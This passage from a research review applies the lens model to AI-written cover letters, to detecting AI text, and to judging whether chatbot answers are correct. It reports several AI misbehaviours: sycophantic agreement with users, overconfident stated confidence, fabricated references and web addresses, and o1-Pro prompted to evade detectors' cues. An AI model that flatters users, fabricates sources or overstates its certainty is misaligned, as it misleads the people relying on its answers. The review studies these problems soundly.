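Both figures measure how much employers used the cue, not how valid it was. Cui and colleagues conclude from them that letters became less informative about ability, but callbacks and offers only show employers' decisions, and employers may distrust a valid cue or trust an invalid one. The direct evidence that tailoring lost validity comes from Galdin and Silbert's data on completed jobs.

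Employers relied slightly more on review scores. The link between an applicant's review-score rank and callbacks strengthened by 5%, while the link with offers did not change. Page layout may explain part of the increase, because the platform lists applicants in order of this score. An employer who stops reading letters and contacts the first few applicants on the list will appear to value reputation more.

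Access to the tool initially helped workers get callbacks. Using it raised the callback rate by an estimated 3.56 percentage points from a base of 7%, although the estimate is imprecise. The advantage tapered off after two months, even though workers with access still sent more tailored letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers had become better at recognizing AI-written letters. Employers could also have learned to discount all tailored letters a little, without recognizing which ones were written by AI.

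The share of jobs that led to an interview, an award or a completed project did not noticeably change. This is only weak evidence that employers chose workers as well as before, because a less able worker may also finish the job.

### When AI makes a signal more informative

AI can make writing easier without making people harder to judge. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a pitch as the sum of the sender's effort, expertise, boost from AI and random noise. If AI improved every pitch by the same amount, and everyone knew it, the best pitches would still be the best and no information would be lost. The effect of AI therefore depends on how the boost varies between people, especially its covariance with expertise, which is positive if experts gain more from AI than non-experts do.

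Suppose the quality of a pitch is the sum of expertise and noise, each with a variance of 1. Without AI, quality correlates at .71 with expertise. Now let the boost from AI vary between people, with a variance of .25. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, it acts as additional noise and the correlation falls to .67. If the boost and expertise have a covariance of −.2, so that non-experts gain more, the correlation falls to .59. With a covariance of +.2, it rises to .74. The correlation returns to .71 at a covariance of about +.11, so AI has to help experts noticeably more than others to make up for the noise it adds.

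A strongly negative covariance can also improve accuracy in this model, because good writing then becomes reliable evidence against expertise, like the reversed cue in the three-cue example. The model assumes that evaluators know the covariance, but real employers may not.

The cover-letter table has a negative covariance even when 60% of each group uses the tool. The tool adds only 6 tailored letters among the able applicants, because most of them would have tailored their letters without it, and 24 among the others.

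Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with people who had work experience in data science or consulting. Each participant wrote one pitch for a job in their own field and one for a job they weren't qualified for, then revised the pitches with ChatGPT. Evaluators with hiring experience estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. They knew that half of the pitches came from experts, and they knew which writers had access to ChatGPT. A parallel experiment used business ideas and people with investing experience.

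Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. Pitches improved overall, but non-experts' pitches improved more, so experts and non-experts became harder to tell apart. The estimated covariance was slightly negative (−.012, p = .072). But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate. A plausible explanation is that imperfect English had hidden some of what these experts knew.

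The size of the loss may not carry over to real hiring. Fradkin objected in the interview that the participants came from a survey platform and were not job candidates, and Cowgill agreed that the experiment was a proof of concept. The evaluators also knew who had access to AI, whereas employers on Freelancer.com had to guess. In Cui and colleagues' model, AI adds the same amount to every user's letter, but unequal access still makes letters less informative because employers can't tell users from non-users.

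### What recruiters look for in a letter

A better cover letter may not win an interview if AI improves the parts that recruiters care least about. For *Labor Market Signals*, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2026, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 job-seeking students in the Netherlands. The students had an hour to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC, and only a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies then graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

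Letters from the ChatGPT group scored more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and weaker applicants gained most, but the group's chances of an interview did not improve. Recruiters decided whom to interview mainly by how clearly the letter was written and how well it explained the applicant's motivation. ChatGPT improved the more standard parts, such as introductions and conclusions, but not the explanation of motivation, although students repeatedly asked it for help with that. It reduced grammatical errors by 39% but also used longer words, and recruiters found the letters no clearer overall.

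A cover letter contains many cues, and ChatGPT mostly changed those that had little influence on recruiters' judgments (low utilization, in lens-model terms). The students used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so current models may well write convincing accounts of motivation too. The experiment measured recruiters' opinions rather than how well the applicants would have done the job, so it can't show which parts of a letter were valid cues.

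In a second experiment, 401 recruiters evaluated some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at telling which writers had access to ChatGPT. This makes it less likely that employers on Freelancer.com had learned to spot AI-written letters within two months, although the letters there were shorter and came from a single tool. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues told recruiters which letters had involved ChatGPT, the best letters written without it received higher ratings and more invitations. Ratings of weak and average letters did not change systematically. Recruiters apparently saw an excellent letter as stronger evidence if the applicant had written it alone, as Spence's condition would predict.

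### Evidence that is harder to fake

Employers who discount letters need other evidence. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, evaluators' demand for costlier information, such as background checks or market research, rose by 6% to 9% when writers had access to ChatGPT. On Freelancer.com, the easiest alternative to check was the review score. It remained a valid cue after March 2024, as workers with higher scores were still more likely to finish with five stars. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible characteristics together explain only about 3% of the variation in the ability that letters used to reveal. Relying on review scores also puts newcomers, however able, at a disadvantage because they have no record yet.

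Supervised work trials are harder to fake. Vaccari's model assumes that able applicants have a larger advantage in a trial than in writing, with or without AI, so trials can still separate applicants when letters no longer do. But in the model, raising the minimum amount of testing can also make able and less able applicants harder to distinguish, because a company selling AI assistance may respond by serving the less able applicants instead of the able ones. Nobody has yet observed this effect in a real market.

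In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin recommends live conversations and tests for more valuable jobs, and short trial contracts in which an employer pays someone to do the first 10% of a job before deciding on the rest. A trial lets the employer see actual work and helps the employer judge the cues used to choose that person, but it reveals nothing about applicants who never got one.

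## Which cues people use to tell whether a text was written by AI

The recruiters in Abbas Nejad and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance at telling which students had access to ChatGPT. The letters may have contained few valid cues to AI authorship (low task predictability), or the recruiters may have used the cues badly (poor matching or low consistency).

### Profiles written by GPT-2 and GPT-3

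In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments with 4,600 participants to measure which cues people use to identify AI-written text and which cues actually indicate it. The three main experiments used short self-descriptions for Airbnb, dating and freelancer profiles. Half were real. The researchers generated the rest by further training GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT, on tens of thousands of real profiles. Participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor learning the right answer after each judgment improved their results.

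Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance (a kappa of .07, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), so they were not guessing at random. To find the cues they shared, the researchers tested how 15 features of the profiles related to participants' verdicts and to the actual source. The table shows ten of them. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is associated with AI, and one below 1 means it is associated with a human writer.

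| Feature of the profile | Odds ratio for a verdict of "AI" (utilization) | Odds ratio for actual AI authorship (validity) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99* |
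| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01* |
| Length | 0.90 | 1.08* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from 1.

Participants took first-person pronouns, family topics and greater length as signs of a human writer, but none of these cues was clearly valid. They took errors, long words and rare word pairs as signs of AI, although all three were more common in the human profiles. They were right to take nonsense and repetition as signs of AI, but gave repetition far too little weight.

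The odds ratios appear to be per standard deviation of each feature, which makes them comparable. Treating all 15 features as uncorrelated gives a G of about .08, compared with the average of .81 that Karelaia and Hogarth found across many tasks. This figure is rough because features such as family words and first-person pronouns surely correlate, but it suggests that people's use of the features matched their validity very poorly.

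The average weight people give a cue can also hide disagreement about what it indicates. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants to explain their judgments, some said grammatical errors suggested a poor AI, while others said they suggested a fallible human.

Task predictability seems to have been low as well. The researchers had asked other people to label profiles as nonsensical or repetitive, without mentioning AI authorship. Classifying a profile as AI-written if at least a third of its labellers had marked it as either was right 58.8% of the time. That is better than the participants' 51.7% but still poor, even though the rule combined several people's opinions of each profile. A rule that also used rare word pairs would presumably have done better, because they were about as informative as repetition.

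In the last three experiments, the researchers used models of participants' judgments to select AI-written profiles that should seem human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people. So someone who knows how much weight readers give each cue can exploit this without a better language model.

### Newer studies of ordinary readers

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgments of news texts by 1,054 people on the website JudgeGPT. Participants rated texts on a slider between "machine" and "human". Their average ratings did not differ reliably between human texts and texts by six language models, the best of which was GPT-4o.

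The comparison is weak, however, because about 98% of the texts were machine-written, which implies only about 50 judgments of human texts. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly −0.25 to +0.33 standard deviations. That rules out a strong ability to tell the two apart, but not a modest one.

Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments and declined after about 30, which they attribute to learning followed by fatigue. But with so few human texts, participants who become more suspicious will become more accurate without learning any cue. The total works out at about two judgments per participant, although the paper gives a minimum of five, so it is unclear how many people made the later judgments. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an earlier analysis of 918 JudgeGPT evaluations, also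 reports early learning. But its ratings moved towards the end of the scale that the paper labels "human", which would have made participants less accurate. Neither analysis is good evidence that people learn to detect AI text just by reading more of it.

In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) showed 252 people replies to patients' questions from Reddit, each written by either a doctor or GPT-3.5. Each person judged who had written three replies. Those who read about back pain got 2.02 right on average, and those who read about diabetes got 1.42. Guessing would give 1.5. Having the condition or living with someone who did made no difference, and neither did a short training exercise.

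Readers' explanations suggest that they used similar cues for both topics, but that the cues were valid for only one. Many expected a human to show emotion and respond to the patient personally. They found GPT-3.5's replies about back pain generic and formal, whereas 29 comments on its diabetes replies mentioned emotion as a human quality. Giving the cues the same weight for both topics could therefore produce above-chance accuracy for one but not the other. But the experiment used only three questions per condition, with one AI reply to each, so one or two unusual replies could account for the difference. The researchers also asked for explanations after the verdict, and worded the question differently depending on the verdict.

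In *A moral Turing test*, participants identified AI-written moral judgments more often than chance, even after the researchers made GPT-3.5's answers sound more human. They relied particularly on first-person cues, which had been useless for judging profiles.

Studies like these usually measure accuracy and record the reasons readers give, which leaves the validity of each cue unknown. *Mapping Cues of Perceived Humanness* (De Los Santos, 2026), a George Mason University dissertation, applies the lens model to paragraphs from several genres. Two of its three studies estimate validity, utilization and achievement, and the last also compares the eye movements of accurate and inaccurate readers. The abstract describes the design but gives no results.

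### Do valid cues exist?

Language models can now detect AI writing accurately, so the texts must contain valid cues. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single document at a time, with no web access or writing samples, and asked who had written the prose. Across 36,427 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were right 94% to 95% of the time. They matched Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers. Gemini 4 Carbon mistook one of 9,687 human-written English texts for AI writing.

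Newer models are also better at detecting AI-written text. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was 55% accurate when judging the prose of the same 860 documents, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate. GPT-4o must therefore have failed to use cues that were already in the documents. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, found a similar pattern with shorter texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words. They used 15 models from three generations as both writers and detectors. The oldest detectors averaged 52% accuracy, mainly because they labeled almost every text as human-written, and the newest averaged 94%.

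In Desai and colleagues' study, the models' explanations for their verdicts referred to features that people can see, such as hedged assertions. On the separate question of who had supplied the ideas, the explanations listed explicitly stated morals as a sign of AI and precise technical detail as a sign of a human. These explanations may not give the real basis of the verdicts, since a program might rely on statistical patterns that no human reader could notice. People's explanations of their own verdicts may be inaccurate too.

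Better evidence comes from people who can reliably identify AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge 300 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by AI under the same headlines. On the first 60 articles, four people who did not use language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five people who used language models for writing at least weekly caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

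Frequent use does not guarantee such skill. One of the experts came from the researchers' initial group. To find the others, the researchers recruited ten more people with experience of editing AI text, and only four passed the entry tests. Those tests included the first 60 articles, so the four later batches give a fairer estimate of the experts' accuracy. The experts made their only collective error in one of those four batches.

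Non-experts treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experts looked for specific words that AI overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts also expected humans to write more grammatically than AI, but humans made more errors. They took a neutral tone as a sign of AI too, which led them to accuse many journalists of using it. Long words and errors had misled readers of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 profiles in the same way, so people may hold these mistaken ideas whichever model wrote the text.

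Experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They also noticed when everyone quoted in a text sounded alike. No expert used all the valid cues. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in about 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but only one of the five experts noticed that AI favoured certain names.

### Poor matching or low predictability?

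The successful readers and programs mostly had an easier task than the ordinary readers who failed, so using the wrong cues may not be the only reason ordinary readers fail. The articles in Russell and colleagues' study were about 700 words long, and the documents in Desai and colleagues' averaged 751. Jakesch and colleagues' participants had only 30 to 90 words to judge. Overused words and formulaic endings are more likely to appear in a longer text.

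The models also differed. Chat assistants have a recognizable default style that experts can learn, whereas the models that wrote the profiles had been trained on real profiles from the same websites, so their style was closer to that of real users. Having a current frontier model classify those profiles would show whether they contained stronger cues than those the simple rule used.

Texts often mix human and AI writing. Desai and colleagues counted a human text as AI prose if a language model had rewritten or polished it, however lightly. The leading models recognized only 77% to 81% of these cases. In one set of documents, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, and it is debatable whether such a text should be called "AI-written". An employer faces this harder version of the task when reading a cover letter that an applicant drafted and ChatGPT improved.

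Comparing different readers of the same texts avoids these problems. Russell and colleagues had experts and non-experts judge the same 60 articles. The experts' success shows that the articles contained cues a person could use, so the non-experts' near-chance accuracy must reflect poor matching, low consistency or both. The mistaken beliefs in the non-experts' explanations suggest that poor matching was the main cause. With only four non-experts, the size of the gap between the groups is uncertain.

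Poor matching is therefore the better explanation for full-length articles in a chat assistant's default style. For very short profiles from specially trained models, low predictability probably also contributed. Cover letters fall in between, and without a measure of their predictability, we cannot tell from the recruiters' failure which explanation applies to them.

### Cues that expire

A new model can make a cue unreliable, even for accurate readers. Russell and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-Pro, which was released during their study, for the last two batches of articles. One expert, who had caught 93% of the AI articles in the previous batch, caught 17% in the first o1-Pro batch. The expert had not mentioned formality in the two preceding batches but now cited it in two thirds of the explanations, treating contractions, slang and words such as "just" as signs of a human writer, although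 o1-Pro used them often. The researchers gave no feedback, and the expert caught none of the AI articles in the next batch.

Another expert was good at detecting articles by GPT-4o but caught only 80% of those by Claude, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. This reader had used only ChatGPT and relied more than the others on lists of AI words. The weight a reader gives each cue may suit one model's writing but not another's.

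Writers can also avoid cues once they know them. For the final batch, the researchers paid the experts to write down what they looked for, compiled the answers into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that a reader using the guidebook wouldn't detect. Experts had mentioned vocabulary in 70% of their correct explanations for GPT-4o's articles and 57% for o1-Pro's earlier ones, but they did so in 42% for the articles written with the guidebook. Four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of these articles, because other signs remained. For instance, the model now gave people titles such as "Dr." more often than journalists do. But the experts became less confident, and one of the four wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles.

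A word also becomes a less valid cue when human writers use it more. When the experts wrongly accused a human, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the article contained a word like "delve" or "crucial". Suppose a word appears in 20% of AI texts and 2% of human ones, and half of all texts come from AI. A text containing the word then has a 91% chance of being AI-written. If the share of AI texts with the word falls to 4% and the share of human texts rises to 4%, that chance drops to 50%. A reader who still relies on the word will make fewer accusations than before, but half of them will be false.

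Some cues last longer, evidently because a company's models keep some of their style from one version to the next. Desai and colleagues also asked models which company's AI had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including two models released after Opus 5.5. But it did not identify the exact model for any of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. The leading detectors usually named an older model from the same company instead.

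Newer models are generally harder to detect. The 15 detectors in Yuan and colleagues' study had an average accuracy of 80% on texts by Llama 3.3 (2024) and 73% on texts by Claude Opus 4.7 (2026). Generic, highly structured writing often helped detectors identify AI texts, but specific details led them to mistake AI texts for human ones.

### Suspicion when nobody mentions AI

In all these studies, the researchers told readers that some of the texts might come from AI. Outside an experiment, a reader first has to think of the possibility. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether people do. In November 2024, they asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email, such as a thank-you note or a job application, from someone called Alex. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written the message unaided, some that a chatbot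 had written it, some that it could be either, and the rest nothing about who had written it.

Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, diligence and intelligence. On a standardized scale, the average rating was .39 when they believed Alex had written the message and −.94 when they believed a chatbot had. Those who were told nothing about AI gave Alex an average of .43, so they apparently did not discount the message. When the researchers raised the possibility of AI without confirming it, the average fell to .13.

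Zhu and Molnar treat the uncertain rating as a weighted average of the two certain ones to estimate how likely participants thought AI use was. The drop from .39 to .13 is about a fifth of the drop from .39 to −.94, which implies a probability of about 19%. Yet 46% of participants said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, and on average they guessed that 42% of Americans had done so at some point. They seem to have known that the practice was common but not applied that knowledge to the email they were reading.

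Employers on Freelancer.com started to discount tailored letters, apparently without prompting from researchers. They were spending real money and could compare dozens of letters for the same job, whereas Zhu and Molnar's participants read one imaginary email. Suspicion may also have grown since 2024.

A small experiment suggests that people pay little attention to AI authorship even when they can see the source. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements, each on a page from one of six websites. Three sites, like ChatGPT, carried AI-written content, and three, like Wikipedia, carried human-written content. In a surprise test afterwards, participants recognized the statements well but had almost no memory of whether each came from a human or an AI source. They barely remembered the individual websites either, so they may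 have ignored sources altogether.

Some readers suspect AI authorship without being asked about it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, used a language model to score 863 critical reviews of bestselling books on Amazon and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, based on only 37 reviews, and no more than 6% in any other category. The topic may have made readers more likely to suspect AI, or these books may contain more AI writing.

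Some reviewers cited specific evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing. Dibia could not check which books AI had written, so the reviews show what makes readers suspicious but not how often they are right.

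## Which cues people use to tell whether an AI's answer is correct

Someone who asks a chatbot a question knows that an AI wrote the answer but still needs to judge whether it is correct. People often ask because they can't judge that themselves.

Fluency, detail, length and confidence are useful cues to a human speaker's knowledge because they roughly meet Spence's condition. Someone who knows tenancy law can explain it at length with little effort, while someone who doesn't will tend to hesitate or run out of details, and a bluffer risks embarrassment if a listener spots a mistake. A language model can write 300 fluent words about an invented court case as quickly as about a real one, so these cues are weaker evidence that its answer is correct.

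Training may further weaken the link between how confident an answer sounds and whether it is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) suggests two reasons why models sound too confident. The first is that companies train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* (Association for Psychological Science) adds that people generally prefer answers that sound confident. The second reason is that after a model gives an answer, it continues with text that is likely to follow that answer, which will usually be an argument in its favour.

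### The Trustworthiness Assessment Model

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applies Brunswik's lens model to AI systems. In its Trustworthiness Assessment Model, cues link a system's actual trustworthiness to the user's perception of it. The model takes its four conditions for an accurate judgment from the psychologist David Funder's work on how people judge personality. A cue must be relevant (valid, in Brunswik's terms) and available to the user, who must detect it and give it the right weight.

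When a chatbot links to a source, whether the linked page supports the answer is a highly relevant cue to whether the answer is correct. The cue is available if the link works, but users detect it only by opening the page, and to use it they must then trust the answer less if the page doesn't support it. In a lens-model study, utilization would be zero whether users never saw the cue or saw it and ignored it. Users who never saw the cue need it to be more visible, while those who ignored it need to be better informed.

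Trustworthiness also depends on what the user needs. A diagnostic system with 85% accuracy may be good enough for a novice but useless to an expert who does better alone. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues, in *Trustworthy enough?*, found that people varied in how they assessed a medical agent based on a language model, partly because they had different benchmarks and theories of how such systems work. This complication mostly disappears when the criterion is whether a single answer is correct, because that is the same for everyone.

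The model is conceptual, so it doesn't estimate how valid any cue is or how much weight people give it. Those estimates have to come from experiments.

### Do people judge AI information differently?

People seem to judge AI writing by the cues they use for human writing. In an experiment reported in *Equally Credible?* (Ptaszek and Metzger, 2026), participants rated news articles about equally credible whether the label named an AI or a human author, and rated social media posts only slightly higher when it named a human. They also relied on similar cues for AI and human authors. If fluency and detail are less valid cues for AI text, people who weigh them as they do for human text will give them too much weight.

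Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers to nine search queries, such as how often adults need vaccines, and labeled the same text either as AI output or as ordinary search results. People trusted the text less when it was labeled as AI output, although those with a college degree and frequent users of AI trusted it more than others did. Some participants also saw what percentage of users had supposedly found the answer helpful. High percentages raised trust and low ones reduced it, even though the researchers had drawn the numbers at random.

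Neither comparison of labels shows whether people's trust is calibrated to individual answers.

### What users can tell from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can distinguish a language model's correct answers from its wrong ones. They compared users' judgments with probabilities from the model that users normally don't see. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so researchers can read off the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "true".

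In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The table reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. As with take-the-best validity, .5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | Answers correct | AUC of internal probabilities | AUC of users' estimates |
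|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | .75 | .59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | .75 | .60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | .78 | .59 |

Users were only slightly better than chance at telling whether an answer was correct. With GPT-3.5, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic had an AUC of .60, compared with .58 for the rest.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. Someone who expected a chatbot to be right more than 50% of the time was not necessarily wrong about chatbots in general. The choice of questions is a less likely explanation for the low AUC, since the models' internal probabilities ranked the same answers much more accurately.

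All three models are now old. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes the closest newer experiment, which used DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The participants were high-school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions, who were paid for correct judgments. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

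| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help them tell whether it is right. But in their data, the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was larger with every type of explanation than with none. The full reasoning did as well as the two-sided arguments on this measure, though people accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided arguments. Each percentage is based on only about 100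 judgments, so even the difference between a 6-point gap and a 21-point gap could be due to chance.

The same data show how much people rely on whether an explanation seems to make sense. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted 87% of answers when they found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and 36% when they didn't. The reported accuracy figures imply that the answers were correct about 55% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. Expressed as correlations, the cue's utilization was about .53 and its validity about .11. The true utilization may be lower, because participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer and may have dismissed the reasoning behind answers they had already rejected.

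### Length

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to vary the length of their explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, contained only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was correct. The average AUC was .54 with long explanations and .57 with the nine-word version. People therefore treat length itself as a sign that an answer is correct.

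The experiment does not measure how valid a cue length is in everyday use. The researchers set the length of the answers by instruction, so it could not predict correctness. When a model chooses the length itself, longer answers might be better, or they might mostly be answers to harder questions, which would make length a negative cue.

### Expressed confidence

The explanations in that experiment also began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, participants' confidence rose clearly with each increase in stated certainty. *U-Lens* (2026) lists further studies in which expressions of uncertainty changed how much users relied on a model or agreed with it. People evidently use this cue, and they interpret it in a way that would make sense with a human speaker.

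The validity of an AI's stated confidence depends on the model and on how the user asks. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for the probability that their answers were correct. The average was 88%, and 79% of the answers were correct. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, but confidence varied too little to match the differences in accuracy. In the hardest version of one task, which was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models stated an average confidence of 34% when the actual probability of being correct was 10%. On easy tests they tended to be underconfident. Stated confidence is therefore most misleading on hard questions, where users most need a warning.

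For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated probabilities with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score .1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored .103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored .105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than .1875.

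A Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on the validity of stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored .143 by stating 82.7% for every question. Its actual score implies that its stated confidence correlated with correctness at .53 or more. For the human, who was right 70.5% of the time, the same calculation gives a correlation of at least .70. Correlations this high are easier to reach on this test than in ordinary use, because a quarter of the questions were designed to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

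Other results are less encouraging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assigned similar confidence to their correct and wrong answers. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it came from the model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that, for models without a separate reasoning stage, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would decline to answer than of whether it was right. Both findings fit Steyvers and colleagues' suggestion that a model's text tends to support whatever answer it has already given. How models are asked may also matter, since Michael and colleagues had them reason step by step on all but one of their tests and, in multiple-choice questions, assign a probability to every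 option.

Most users never ask for a numerical confidence estimate and have to rely on the model's wording. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) told 13 models to use phrases such as "it is likely" when uncertain. They estimated a model's actual certainty by having it answer the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the first. Average certainty varied little from phrase to phrase, with a standard deviation across phrases of 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The certainty behind a given phrase also changed from one task to another.

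For most models, the ranking of phrases was fairly consistent across tasks, but this was partly because it included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from .88 to .27 for one model, Qwen3-32B. A user may therefore learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but little from whether the hedge is "probably" or "perhaps".

### Citations

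In Li and Aral's experiment, adding references to AI answers raised trust, and invalid or made-up references raised it as much as valid ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask their own questions on a website that returned ChatGPT's answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the links came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer. Citations raised trust even then, and one citation raised it as much as five.

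Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones in this study. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address, which they did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Random and relevant citations looked identical to anyone who didn't do this, so the difference presumably came from people who had checked at least one. In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model's terms, the mismatch between citation and answer was relevant and available, but most people didn't detect it.

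The validity of citations as a cue has changed with the technology. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts an early test in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Systems that search the web do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. However, the same paper reports that 3% to 13% of web addresses were fabricated.

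*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares 2025 and 2026 models from the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, all without web access. The newer models cited far more and gave more fabricated references per answer, possibly because the companies had trained them to cite with a search tool. A user who learned to trust a chatbot's citations when it had web search could be misled by the same chatbot with search turned off.

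### Agreement with the user

When another person independently reaches the same conclusion as you, you have more reason to believe it. Suppose a user's first guess on yes-or-no questions is right 60% of the time, and an AI that works independently is right 80% of the time. When they agree, their answer is right 86% of the time.

If the AI instead goes along with the user in half the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, its accuracy drops to 70%. When it agrees with the user, it is now right only 69% of the time. When it disagrees, it is still right 73% of the time. An AI that always agreed would be right 60% of the time, as often as the user alone.

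Palod and colleagues cite research showing that training models to please users can make them agree more and be less accurate, a tendency known as sycophancy. They suspect that it also makes explanations too persuasive, but they did not vary agreement in their experiment. We therefore know less about how much weight users give to agreement, and how valid a cue it is for current models, than we do for citations or stated confidence. The bias doesn't always favour the user, since some models assigned more confidence to their own wrong answers than to the user's.

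### When the wording does track accuracy

Confident wording could become a better cue. Steyvers and colleagues showed that models already contain useful information about whether their answers are correct, and companies could train models to express it. Stated probabilities show some progress. On the age-at-death task, Michael and colleagues' reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5% and were right 54.2% of the time, while the other models stated 66.5% and were right 52.8% of the time. But newer models are not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, had the worst score on *ConfidenceBench*, .367.

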